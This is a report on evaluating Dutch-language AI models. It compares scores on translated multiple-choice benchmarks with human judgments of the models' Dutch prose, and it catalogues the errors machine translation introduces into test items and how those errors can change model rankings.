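Averaged over both languages and all settings, the translators traced 16% of their marks clearly to English and saw no influence from English in 61%. One clear case was *verkeerscongestatie* for "traffic congestion", which a Dutch speaker would call a *file*. *Verkeer* is the Dutch word for traffic, and the joining *s* is correct, but *congestatie* is "congestion" with a Dutch-looking ending.

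The 16% is a rough figure. In Dutch, GEITje's share was 24% with the long prompt at its normal temperature, and 4% to 6% in its other two settings. GEITje's articles were short and had few marks, so a few repeated phrases caused much of that difference. One article mentioned the "Tour of California" six times, and the translator marked it as English every time.

### Zephyr's first place on the leaderboard

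Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux included Zephyr because it was among the best open models on Vanroy's 2023 leaderboard. Its average over the four translated tests was 0.49, the highest of 17 models. GEITje Chat was close behind with 0.47.

The leaderboard therefore put Zephyr slightly ahead of GEITje. With the long prompt, however, the translators marked Zephyr's Dutch about three times as often as GEITje's, and with the short prompt, most of Zephyr's articles weren't in Dutch at all. Letter scoring can't detect either of these problems in a model's writing.

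Not all four tests favoured Zephyr, though:

| Translated test | Zephyr 7B Beta | GEITje Chat |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Zephyr's higher average came from knowledge questions. GEITje was well ahead on HellaSwag, the scene-continuation test, and Vanroy suggested that its thorough Dutch training had given it a better grasp of Dutch grammar and phrasing. HellaSwag therefore ranked the model that wrote better Dutch first, even though the test was translated and multiple-choice, but this didn't show in the average of the four tests.

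HellaSwag isn't a reliable measure of fluency either. Four older GPT-style models trained only on Dutch scored 0.24 or 0.25 on it, about what random guessing gives with four options. Vanroy suspected that the ten worked examples in the prompt were too long for these models' context windows.

Vanroy's Dutch version of Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 0.43 on the leaderboard, and Meta's original averaged 0.44. In conversation, he found that the original often switched back to English and that his version did much better. He was judging his own model, but his impression fits what the translators later found for Zephyr.

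The comparison of Zephyr and GEITje is the best direct evidence that a model can score high on translated tests and still write poor Dutch. It covers only two models and one kind of text, and GEITje Chat V2 may differ from the GEITje Chat on the leaderboard. Vanroy also gave no confidence intervals, so a lead of 0.02 means little. The gap in the translators' marks is far too large for these limitations to explain, but we can't tell from one case how common such mismatches are.

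### GEITje and Mistral in the Fietje results

The Fietje paper has newer scores for a similar pair. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 is the chat version by Mistral itself, whose description of the model mentions only English. GEITje 7B Ultra is Vanroy's improved GEITje. Both descend from the same base model, Mistral 7B v0.1, so they have the same size and the same vocabulary. These are their weighted F1 scores from Vanroy, next to what a model would get by picking labels at random:

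| Test | Origin | Mistral 7B Instruct | GEITje 7B Ultra | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | translated | 32.3 | 24.4 | about 25 |
| ARC | translated | 36.7 | 29.1 | about 25 |
| Book reviews (DBRD) | native | 79.7 | 90.0 | about 50 |
| Dutch CoLA | native | 40.3 | 46.6 | about 50 |
| XLWIC-NL (word senses) | native | 40.0 | 44.5 | about 50 |

Mistral scores higher than GEITje on both translated tests but lower on all three native ones. In the overall ranking of 14 models, Mistral comes fifth and GEITje sixth, so a reader who looks only at the ranking would slightly prefer the model without Dutch training. On Dutch CoLA, which tests grammatical judgment, Mistral comes last of the 14. Vanroy suggests that Mistral's general training gave it a reasonable understanding of Dutch, but that grammatical nuances remain difficult for it.

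The last column of the table somewhat weakens the apparent split between translated and native tests. On Dutch CoLA and XLWIC-NL, both models score below random guessing. A model can score this low by giving nearly the same answer every time. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad sentences, a model that always answers *grammaticaal* gets a weighted F1 of only 33. Nine of the 14 models are below 50 on Dutch CoLA, and all 14 are below 50 on XLWIC-NL, including GEITje Ultra, which ranks first there. These scores may reflect which label a model tends to give more than how much Dutch it knows. GEITje's lead on the book reviews is real, since both models are far above guessing, but recognising an enthusiastic review has little to do with writing well.

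The base versions, before any chat training, don't show the split either. Base Mistral beats base GEITje on Dutch CoLA by 48.0 to 43.7 and on the book reviews by 63.7 to 46.3, and the two are within a point of each other on ARC and XLWIC-NL. If training on Dutch text had given GEITje a better feel for Dutch grammar, its base version should have scored higher than Mistral's on Dutch CoLA.

Taking all 14 models together, those with high scores on translated tests usually also did well on Dutch CoLA. One way to see this is to rank the models on each test and correlate the ranks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. From Vanroy's table, the correlation of Global MMLU with each other test is:

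| Test | Rank correlation with Global MMLU |
|---|---|
| ARC | 0.85 |
| Dutch CoLA | 0.72 |
| Book reviews | 0.63 |
| XLWIC-NL | −0.09 |

The correlation of 0.72 with Dutch CoLA is fairly high for two such different tests. Mistral Instruct is the big exception, fifth on one and last on the other. The best model on Dutch CoLA was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small multilingual model that also came first on Global MMLU and ARC. Mistral and GEITje are therefore a striking but atypical pair, and any general argument based on them needs caution.

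### A test where the model must produce the word

Unlike the five Fietje tests, a newer benchmark gives the model no answer options. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) presents puzzles in which the model has to come up with a Dutch word that fits all three clues. In one example, the clues are a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the surname of the coach Dick Advocaat, the name of the drink and the Dutch word for a lawyer.

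The puzzles come from the 97,707 disambiguation pages on Dutch Wikipedia, which list the different things a title can refer to. Automatic filters removed titles that weren't in a Dutch lexical database, pages with too few senses and topics that few people look up, which left 2,087 candidates. Two curators then checked these by hand. They dropped puzzles that were obscure, had more than one good answer, could be solved from a single clue or weren't specific to Dutch, and they rewrote the clues of the rest. The final set has 222 puzzles, of which 200 form the test.

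The benchmark, TSW-NL for short, avoids several of the faults Vanroy listed. It uses native Dutch puzzles with open answers, which a script can score by checking for an exact match. Each model was given every puzzle in all six possible clue orders, and its score is the average. The prompt requires the answer in JSON, which Vanroy had objected to in another test, but the scoring software also accepts some plain-text answers.

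The puzzles are somewhat less Dutch than they appear. Of the ten sample puzzles in the paper, the ones with the answers *amber*, *rood*, *pijp* and *code* work about as well in English (amber, red, pipe and code). A model can solve these by finding the English word and translating it. Only 47 of the 600 clues refer to something specifically Dutch, such as a TV presenter or a brewery.

Nine native speakers tried the 200 puzzles, with three people answering each one. Their average score was 54.0%, and 43 puzzles received no correct answer. The table shows some of the results.

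| Solver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 56.3% |
| **Native speakers** | **54.0%** |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.3% |
| EuroLLM-9B Instruct | 25.8% |
| ChocoLlama 3 8B Instruct (Dutch-adapted) | 15.0% |
| GEITje 7B Ultra (Dutch-adapted) | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 14.2% |
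| Fietje 2 Chat (Dutch-adapted) | 9.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 5.1% |

Here GEITje beats Mistral, solving about 30 puzzles to Mistral's 10. The gap is widest on the puzzles that all three people solved, where GEITje got 25.1% right and Mistral 8.2%. On those that nobody solved, the two were close, at 5.0% and 3.5%. We would expect this pattern if GEITje simply knows more Dutch. On Global MMLU and ARC, Mistral scores higher than GEITje.

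Van Noord and Voors did not find the same large gain from Dutch training in the other pair they compared. ChocoLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B with further Dutch training, scored 15.0% against 14.2% for its parent, which isn't a significant difference. Perhaps Llama 3 was already better at Dutch than Mistral and so had less to gain, but we can't tell from these scores.

Larger multilingual models also did far better than any of the Dutch-adapted ones. Even EuroLLM-9B, which is only slightly bigger than GEITje and ChocoLlama, scored more than ten points higher. A small model chosen only for its extra Dutch training would have scored poorly on this test.

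TSW-NL is closer to writing than a multiple-choice test is. A model that answers with an English word or an invented one gets the puzzle wrong, whereas constrained decoding would have prevented both answers. But a single noun involves no word order, verb endings or register, so a model that solves every puzzle could still write clumsy paragraphs. Van Noord and Voors point out that the benchmark doesn't test generation beyond single words, and they don't present it as a measure of general Dutch ability.

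### Other reasons for the reversal

Mistral and GEITje differ in more than how much Dutch they know, so the reversal between them has several possible causes.

Mistral may have scored lower partly because it struggled with the instructions. When van Noord and Voors put one solved puzzle in the prompt, Mistral's score rose from 3.5% to 10.5% and GEITje's fell from 15.0% to 11.0%, so the gap almost vanished. With three or more solved puzzles, GEITje led again, by 4.5 to 7 points. These scores are noisy, because each comes from a single run with one clue order, and one puzzle is worth half a point. A fair guess is that about half of Mistral's deficit came from not understanding what kind of answer the prompt called for. Since the prompt was in Dutch, that is also a weakness in Dutch, but it isn't a gap in vocabulary.

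The chat training could also explain GEITje's advantage on the native tests. Vanroy tuned GEITje Ultra on Dutch conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Since the base models don't show this advantage, the later training may have mattered more than the 10 billion tokens of Dutch text. A benchmark that compares only the finished models can't separate the two effects.

Exposure to Wikipedia is a less convincing explanation for the TSW-NL scores. The puzzles come from Dutch Wikipedia, so a model trained on a lot of it might have an advantage. But Fietje was trained on all of it, and its two chat versions scored only 7.0% and 9.3%.

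General ability explains a good part of the pattern. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), the model's technical report, gives translated test scores for the base versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Van Noord and Voors tested the chat versions of the same models. On ARC, EuroLLM-9B comes first, followed by Salamandra 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The order on TSW-NL is the same, except that Llama is ahead of Salamandra. On MMLU, however, Llama is ahead of EuroLLM, and Salamandra is last by almost ten points. The comparison therefore depends on which translated test is used, as it did for Zephyr.

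The test setup matters at least as much. Base Mistral 7B scored 27 on translated ARC in the Fietje paper, 43 on the 2023 leaderboard and 57 in the EuroLLM report. The last figure may be for a later version of Mistral, but the Fietje setup also differed in having no worked examples in the prompt and using sampled labels. A small difference between two models in one table may disappear in another.

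Finally, the studies tested different versions of GEITje. The translators read articles by GEITje Chat V2, while the Fietje and TSW-NL scores are for GEITje Ultra. Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux considered Ultra the better chatbot, but it came out after they had started. They didn't test Mistral Instruct either. Mistral Instruct and GEITje Ultra, the pair with the clearest reversal, therefore have scores on six tests but no ratings of their prose. It is plausible that Mistral writes worse Dutch than GEITje, but this is an inference, whereas the evidence against Zephyr comes from actual articles.

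### Current models

All the small models in this comparison are now outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol, which van Noord and Voors tested in July 2026, solved 88.8% of the puzzles, while the native speakers solved 54.0%. It also solved 72.5% of the puzzles that none of the three people had solved. It is no longer reasonable to say that the best models lack vocabulary.

Some of that score has little to do with Dutch. Sol scores 18.9 points lower with reasoning turned off, and the two curators think reasoning helps it generate and check more candidate answers. A person who goes through a long list of possible words would also do better at these puzzles without becoming a better writer.

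Evidence about the prose of current models is thinner and mostly indirect. According to van der Meulen (2026), in *Dutch Needs Its Own AI Models*, two experts from the research institutes imec and TNO recently told the Taalunie, the Dutch-Flemish body for language policy, that most large language models understand and produce Dutch quite well. Van der Meulen, a linguist who used to work at the Taalunie, sees their knowledge of Dutch and Flemish culture as the weak point. Durf Denken's *Is AI changing the way we speak and write?*, an undated page from Ghent University, describes an English bias in models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude that affects their Dutch, along with a growing number of anglicisms. The two views are compatible, since a text can be correct and readable and still show English influence. Both are expert impressions, though, without counts like those of the translators.

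Studies of practical writing tend to be published after newer models have come out. For *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?* (2026), Janssen, Raven and colleagues ran their tests in late 2023 and early 2024, around the time of the news article study. They had three professional editors with more than 20 years of experience rewrite four Dutch business letters, then had ChatGPT rewrite the same letters with three different prompts. The best prompt asked for B1, an intermediate level on the European scale for language learners, and produced error-free letters that came close to the editors' versions in readability. A vaguer prompt to make the text "reader-focused" produced less clear letters with false inferences, and a prompt that imitated the editors' steps also did worse than the B1 prompt.

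So even an old version of ChatGPT could produce a decent Dutch letter with the right instructions. But rewriting a letter is easier than composing one, because the original supplies the content and much of the wording. The readability measure is also based on features such as unfamiliar words and sentence length, so a sentence can score well and still be unidiomatic. As with Zephyr, the prompt made a large difference, and a benchmark with one fixed prompt per task won't measure that effect.

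The Amsterdam evaluation is more current. Samson and colleagues had GEITje 7B Ultra, Fietje 2 and newer multilingual models such as EuroLLM 22B and Mistral Large 3 simplify and summarise Dutch texts. The same models therefore have scores for both writing tasks and multiple-choice questions. But the written texts were scored automatically, which can't replace a reader's opinion of the Dutch.

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) comes closer to the comparison that Dutch needs. It measures fluency in Norwegian separately from reading comprehension and from writing tasks such as summarisation. The researchers trained a Norwegian model to score fluency and checked that its scores matched manual ratings. The multilingual Mistral Nemo scored 65% for fluency. A model tuned on translated data scored 86%, and one that learned by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian output scored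 92%. If a dozen current models were scored this way in Dutch, we could check whether those with better reading comprehension also write better Dutch.

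## Faults that machine translation puts into test items

Developers usually translate English tests into other languages by machine, as they did for two large multilingual collections that include Dutch. Okapi's developers used ChatGPT to translate ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA for its 2023 release. For EU20, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues used DeepL to translate the same four tests and GSM8K's school maths problems into 20 European languages (*Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, 2024). Human translators did not check the EU20 items, according to Barth and Rehm's *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025).

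### From an English item to a translated one

A test item has separate fields for the question, the answer options and the position of the right answer. Software translates the question and options in place and leaves the position of the right answer unchanged. In some projects people then correct the translation, while in others the developers publish it without correction.

Some errors in translated tests come from the English original, as Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. One ARC question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake as *terrestrische Pflanzen*.

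The EU20 software sends DeepL the question and options together as one string, with a marker between the parts that DeepL leaves unchanged. For Global MMLU, Google Translate handled questions and answers separately, according to *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026).

Machine translation can leave out parts of a test item. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, checked the structure of every EU20 item. The position of the right answer always matched the English. But 327 of the 10,042 English HellaSwag items in the evaluation set had empty answer options when translated into at least one language, and 257 of those had them in two or more. Thellmann et al. suspect that DeepL had trouble with endings that are only sentence fragments. Missing text was rarer in MMLU, where it affected 678 of 280,840 translated items.

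Some answer options also stayed in English. In 2024, Thellmann and colleagues estimated the share of such faults by counting translations with very low automatic quality scores. The highest shares were 2.3% of items for HellaSwag in Italian, 2.1% for MMLU in Portuguese and 1.8% for ARC in Estonian. These figures are closer to a minimum, because they leave out any faults in translations with higher scores.

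Barth and Rehm point out that one bad option can spoil a whole item. If the correct option is blank, a model that could have answered the question has no right answer to choose. A blank wrong option makes guessing easier.

Faults can also arise when the software sorts items into sets. EU20's HellaSwag took the solved examples in its prompts from the test questions, so a question could appear in its own prompt along with the answer. With ten examples per prompt, this happens for about one question in a thousand and adds at most 0.08 percentage points to a score. ARC's translated example sets combined its easy and hard questions, which the English version keeps separate.

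A quick look before release would catch the worst faults. One item in the published Icelandic ARC that EuroEval uses consists of *gös* ("gases") repeated 399 times. EuroEval's code checks for overly repetitive items, but anyone who downloads the data directly still gets this one.

### Words translated without their context

An answer option is often a single word, which gives a translation system little to go on. Thellmann and colleagues found several EU20 items that a model solved in English but not in translation, because the meaning had changed:

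- In a French MMLU item, "Wrong" as a moral judgment became *Faux*, which means that a statement is false.
- In a Danish ARC item, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time.
- In a Slovenian maths problem, feet became metres, which ruined the calculation.

Dutch has the same trap as French. *Onjuist* is a good translation of "wrong" for a statement, but not for stealing a bicycle.

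Machine translation can also mistake the Roman numeral I for the English pronoun. Some MMLU questions list statements I, II and III, with options like "Only I". Yukhymenko and colleagues found a Ukrainian version that used the pronoun *я*, so the option means "only me". The same mistake in Dutch would produce *Alleen ik* instead of *Alleen I*.

Context also matters for register, because Dutch, German and Hungarian require a choice between formal and informal address and English does not. A Hungarian item in EU20 HellaSwag uses the informal form in its advice to talk to a grieving family, then switches to the formal form in the next sentence. For an ARC question about a school experiment, DeepL used the informal German *Wiederhole die Untersuchung* ("Repeat the investigation") and ChatGPT used the formal *Wiederholen Sie*. Either form is acceptable German if the text uses it consistently.

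### Options that no longer fit the question

Dutch nouns take either *de* or *het*, where English has only "the". Suppose an English item reads "The part of a plant that makes most of its sugar is the ...", with the options leaf, root, stem and flower. (This item and the other Dutch ones below are invented.) *Blad* (leaf) takes *het*, while *wortel*, *stengel* and *bloem* take *de*.

If the question ends in *is het ...*, only *blad* fits, and a model can get the item right without knowing any biology. If it ends in *is de ...*, the right answer is the only one that doesn't fit. A system that translates the question without seeing the options could easily write *de*, since it is the more common article. Rewriting the item as a full question solves both problems: *Welk deel van een plant maakt de meeste suiker?* ("Which part of a plant makes most of its sugar?")

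This problem is worst in WinoGrande, a test in which the model has to work out which of two nouns belongs in a gap. Thellmann and colleagues warned that gendered nouns make it easier. Yukhymenko and colleagues give a Ukrainian example about people who worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket. The verb after the gap has a neuter ending, and only the word for bed is neuter. The same thing can happen in Dutch:

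*Ze waren bang dat de wijn het bed en de deken zou verpesten, maar het ___ bleef schoon.*

In the Dutch translation of "They were afraid the wine would ruin the bed and the blanket, but the ___ stayed clean," the article before the gap is *het*. The answer therefore has to be *bed*, because *deken* (blanket) takes *de*. For Ukrainian, Yukhymenko and colleagues print all the possible verb endings, so the grammar no longer shows which noun is correct. A Dutch version could use *de/het* before the gap.

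### Sentences cut in the wrong place

HellaSwag often separates the beginning of a text from its possible endings in the middle of a sentence. One item starts with "A man is sitting on a roof. he", and one ending is "starts pulling up roofing on a roof". This cut works in Dutch because the verb can follow *hij* just as it follows "he".

Some sentence-completion items break in translation because of where the English sentence is cut. An example is the context "The boy steps up to the line. He is going to throw" with the ending "the ball at the pins". Dutch puts the infinitive last, as in *Hij gaat de bal naar de kegels gooien*. Translating the two parts separately gives *Hij gaat gooien* and *de bal naar de kegels*, which don't make a Dutch sentence when put together. Any ending that starts with an object has the same problem. To repair the item, the translator has to move the cut to just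 after *gaat* and put *gooien* at the end of every option.

Sometimes the verb has to move in the other direction, from the ending into the beginning. English can split a sentence into "Then the girl" and "throws the stick", but Dutch needs *Dan gooit het meisje de stok*, with the verb before the subject. A translation that keeps the English split produces *Dan het meisje gooit de stok*, the same error as in the faulty BLiMP-NL sentence *Vorig jaar Roos heeft*. If all four endings have this fault, the software compares the probabilities of four ungrammatical sentences.

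Machine translation can also make wrong answers more sensible, which is a problem for HellaSwag because its wrong endings are often strange on purpose. One English ending has a crowd at a piñata party "cheer for the child getting hit". DeepL's Danish version keeps this, but in ChatGPT's version the crowd cheers for the child to hit the piñata, which makes much more sense. If that ending was meant to be wrong, ChatGPT's translation made the item harder.

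### Three linguists check Icelandic tests

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, measured how common such faults are in Icelandic. They took random samples from twelve tests that two public leaderboards use: EuroEval and one run by the Icelandic company Miðeind. Each sample was a tenth of the test, up to 250 items. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated every item as one of the following:

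- valid
- flawed, with errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary
- severely flawed, for example because the answer is wrong or the translation is clearly poor

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. These are the results for six of the tests:

| Icelandic test | Origin | Items rated | Alpha | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
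| HellaSwag | machine-translated | 250 | 0.22 | no valid items |
| MMLU | machine-translated | 28 | 0.31 | under 10% valid |
| ARC (EuroEval's version) | machine-translated | 112 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC (Miðeind's version) | machine-translated, names adapted | 112 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | questions by a model | 250 | 0.71 | under half valid |
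| WinoGrande | translated and localised by people | 109 | 0.54 | no severely flawed items |

The HellaSwag result is the most certain, despite the low alpha, because the raters disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed, and none of them rated any item valid. With no valid items in a random sample of 250, the valid share of the whole test is very unlikely to be much above 1%. The MMLU figure is less certain, because 10% of 28 items is fewer than three and the confidence interval for alpha runs from 0.01 to 0.62.

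Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, so the choice of model can't explain why 55% of the items are valid in one and 20% in the other. Different instructions or processing probably account for much of the difference, though the raters also agreed less on the version with fewer valid items.

Even the better version has some serious mistakes. The software seems to have replaced most names with Icelandic ones, and Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his method for reducing bacteria in milk. Both versions also get scientific terms wrong. In a question about a protist, a kind of single-celled organism, EuroEval's version uses the Icelandic word for antibody and leaves "bi-flagellate autotroph" in English.

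Belebele is a reading comprehension test whose makers said that people fluent in both languages had translated it without machine translation. But in one item where all the options should be countries or regions, the Icelandic version gives the correct answer, Turkey, as *kalkúnn* (the bird) instead of *Tyrkland* (the country). Ingimundarson and colleagues reasonably conclude that at least some of the translators used machine translation. EuroEval also has Belebele in Dutch, where the equivalent mistake would be *kalkoen* for *Turkije*, but a fault in the Icelandic translation is little evidence of one in the Dutch.

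Tests made from native text had faults too. ScaLA's word deletions and swaps sometimes left a sentence that was still correct Icelandic. Its source texts included parliamentary transcripts with notes such as *Forseti hringir* ("Speaker rings") in the middle of sentences. In NQiI, a question-answering dataset, a question about the capital of Bolivia was paired with a passage about Kim Jong-un.

The study's raters knew which tests were machine-translated and set out to examine flaws in benchmarks, so they may have been stricter with those tests. They also didn't separate factual errors from language errors, although a model may well understand a clumsily worded question. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the flaws affect the ranking of models.

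These percentages don't carry over to Dutch. In a 2024 translation competition, the best system scored 84.9 out of 100 from English into Icelandic and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9, compared with 93.1 for human translators. Translation systems have far more Dutch than Icelandic text to learn from, and Dutch grammar is closer to English, so we should expect fewer poor translations. Blank options and misread Roman numerals depend less on how well a system handles the language, so Dutch tests can have those faults too.

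EuroEval classes the Icelandic versions of HellaSwag and MMLU as unofficial, but its official Dutch datasets include both tests. The Dutch versions may be much better, but a similar check by Dutch speakers would be more useful than the Icelandic one.

### Quality scores for the EU20 tests

Thellmann and colleagues used automatic methods for their 2026 EU20 audit so they could cover Dutch and 19 other languages. The first, xCOMET-XXL, is a neural network that compares a translation with its source and predicts the translation's quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

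Dutch had a median score of 0.85 across the five tests, just behind German, Danish and Swedish (about 0.87 to 0.88) and ahead of Polish, Finnish and Spanish (about 0.82). Latvian was lowest at 0.75. DeepL's Dutch translations scored higher than Okapi's ChatGPT translations on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, the three tests compared.

For the second method, three language models marked errors in the translations. Thellmann and colleagues counted an error only if at least two models marked the same type of error, and called an item clean if at least two found nothing wrong. The table shows both measures and the typical length of a translated item. The ranges cover all 20 languages.

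| Test | Median quality score | Median length in words | Clean items, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.97–0.98 | 27–44 | 72.6% |
| MMLU | 0.83–0.94 | 38–59 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79–0.92 | 58–88 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.80–0.90 | 73–99 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.42–0.65 | 112–183 | 19.3% |

Dutch, Danish, Swedish, German and French generally had more clean items than the Baltic and Balkan languages. But the differences between tests were much larger than those between languages, so a Dutch HellaSwag item is more likely to have an error than a Latvian ARC item.

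The share of clean items falls steadily as the items get longer, and length may explain much of the gap. If errors were spread evenly over the text, the share of clean items would be:

```
share of clean items = e^(−r × n)

r = errors per word
n = number of words in the item
```

The middle of each length range gives about 0.9 errors per 100 words for ARC and 1.1 for HellaSwag, with the other three between 0.6 and 0.9. This rough calculation suggests that DeepL didn't make many more mistakes per word on HellaSwag. HellaSwag's items are three to five times as long as ARC's, so fewer of them are free of errors. The models also rated more of HellaSwag's accuracy errors as major (88%, against 74% for ARC).

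The models mostly flagged errors of meaning and rated nearly all the fluency errors as minor, but they may be bad at noticing unnatural phrasing. The follow-up study by Thellmann and colleagues gives reason to doubt the error counts in general. The study had professional translators mark errors in 225 EU20 items and compared their marks with those of several models. It used 25 items in each of nine languages, including German and Danish but not Dutch.

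In the follow-up, the versions of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Mistral Large used in the earlier audit found only 9%, 8% and 17% of the passages that the translators had marked. GPT-5.2, a newer model, found 44%. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about where an error starts and ends, since a match required at least 80% overlap. Because each language had only one translator, there is no way to know how often two professionals would agree.

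Still, the clean shares in the table are probably too high. In the audit, 57% to 73% of the items in ARC, MMLU and GSM8K were clean. The follow-up used translated cases from the same tests to study model scores, and GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of those cases.

The quality scores have a similar weakness. On MMLU, xCOMET-XXL gave raw DeepL output a higher median score than the human-edited Global MMLU in all five languages that Thellmann and colleagues compared, which didn't include Dutch. DeepL may have done better than Google Translate plus human editing, but xCOMET-XXL may also give higher scores to a certain style of translation. The scores are good for finding the tests and items that people should check first, which is how Thellmann and colleagues recommend using them.

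### Repairing a translated test

The simplest repair is to retranslate only the missing or damaged fields. Thellmann and colleagues did this with DeepL after the audit and logged every change. For HellaSwag, their software can put the beginning of the sentence in front of each ending, so DeepL gets a whole sentence rather than a fragment. If an item still fails, the software sets it aside for a person to check. This process fixes blank options but misses fluent translations with the wrong meaning, because they have no missing fields.

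Yukhymenko and colleagues translate the whole item again, with the question and options in the same prompt. Their most thorough method, T-RANK, works like this:

1. A language model writes several translations of the item, for example five.
2. The model ranks the five from best to worst. It does this five times, with the translations in a different order each time, so that each one appears once in every position.
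3. The model sees the winner alongside the other four and corrects any remaining mistakes.

Changing the order matters because a translation's position affects how models rank it. In a test on Ukrainian MMLU items, the translation in second position got an average rank of 2.06 and the one in fifth position 3.93. Without this bias, every position would average 3. With five translations, the method takes 11 model calls per item, or about 154,000 for the MMLU test set. Another method, USI, takes only six calls per item because the model simply combines the five translations into one.

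Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from another company, then compared the new MMLU translations with Global MMLU. It chose the T-RANK version as better for 62% of items in Ukrainian and 60% in Romanian, and the USI version for 53% in Lithuanian. It chose Global MMLU for 14%, 19% and 25% of items respectively, and rated the rest as draws. The new translations had a clear lead, but only one model judged them.

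The gains were small on ordinary sentences. On a standard Ukrainian set, T-RANK scored 0.845, compared with 0.827 for a simple one-step translation. Asking the model to check its own single translation lowered the score slightly, to 0.821. Yukhymenko and colleagues note that a model told to look for errors may report some that aren't there.

The study covered eight languages from Eastern and Southern Europe, not including Dutch, and used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are old now, so a developer repeating this for Dutch with a current model would probably get better translations with fewer steps. The model would still need instructions for Dutch, such as to keep articles from pointing to the answer and to move the cut in the sentence when the verb has to go last. Ranking the five candidate translations does not fix the article problem if all of them have *het* before the gap.

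People are still the best judges of whether a machine-made test item works. Yukhymenko and colleagues considered an older Bulgarian version of WinoGrande, made by professional translators, better than their own because models scored higher on it. In Icelandic, IcelandicQA, for which people checked and corrected questions written by a model, was much better than the unchecked MultiWikiQA.

People who check test items need to look at more than the language. The only quality check that Ingimundarson and colleagues could find for MultiWikiQA had crowd workers rate how fluent the questions were, and the Icelandic ones averaged about 2.68 out of 3. One question meant to be about the philosopher Salvör Nordal asks for the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, a man the article never mentions, and a reader who sees only the question can't spot that mistake.

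Human checking often covers only part of a test. Yukhymenko and colleagues report that people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text in Global MMLU. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend that native speakers check at least a random sample from each part of a test when checking everything costs too much. Their samples of up to 250 items were enough to show that the Icelandic HellaSwag should be discarded.

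## How translation faults change scores and rankings

Faulty items change a ranking only when they hurt some models more than others. If mistranslations lower every model's score by about the same amount, the best model still comes first. Counting a test's faulty items therefore isn't enough to tell whether its ranking is reliable.

### A formula for damaged items

Let e be the share of damaged items in a test. A model answers a share a of the sound items correctly and a share g of the damaged ones. Its score on the whole test is:

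```
observed accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × g
```

Suppose one item in five is damaged, so e = 0.20, and two models take the test:

| | Sound items (a) | Damaged items (g) | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.720 |
| Model 2 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.734 |

Model 1 is better on sound items, but Model 2 gets a higher overall score because it does better on the damaged ones. If both models scored 0.40 on the damaged items, Model 2's overall score would be 0.704 and Model 1 would correctly rank first. Model 1's overall lead would be 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2 on the sound items alone.

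In general, the order flips when Model 2's advantage on damaged items outweighs Model 1's advantage on sound ones:

```
e × (g₂ − g₁) > (1 − e) × (a₁ − a₂)
```

In the example, that happens once more than about 12% of the items are damaged. If Model 1 led by 10 points on sound items and the g values stayed the same, more than 40% of the items would have to be damaged. Faults are therefore most likely to change the order of models with similar scores.

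The formula also gives the points a model loses:

```
a − observed accuracy = e × (a − g)
```

A few ruinous faults can cost as much as many mild ones.

Models can differ in g because some are better at guessing what the English meant. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examines a German maths problem in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday". Strictly speaking, the error makes the problem unsolvable, but most models solved it anyway. A model that has read a lot of English may also recognise the English phrase behind a literal translation, which would give it a higher g than a model that knows mainly Dutch. This fits Vanroy's suspicion about English-centred models and machine-translated Dutch.

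### What translation errors cost

Thellmann and colleagues estimated the cost in the same 2026 study in which professional translators marked errors in EU20 items. They took 651 translated items from ARC, MMLU and GSM8K and recorded whether eight models answered them correctly, in translation and in the original English. That gave 4,993 pairs of answers. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance of a right answer:

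```
P(right in translation) = σ(β_T × T + β_S × S + β_R × R + constants for language, test and model)

T = 1 if the translation has at least one marked error, otherwise 0
S = 1 if the English original has a problem, otherwise 0
R = 1 if the model answered the English original correctly, otherwise 0
σ = a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1
```

R is included because the items with translation errors may be harder to begin with, in which case models would do badly on them in any language.

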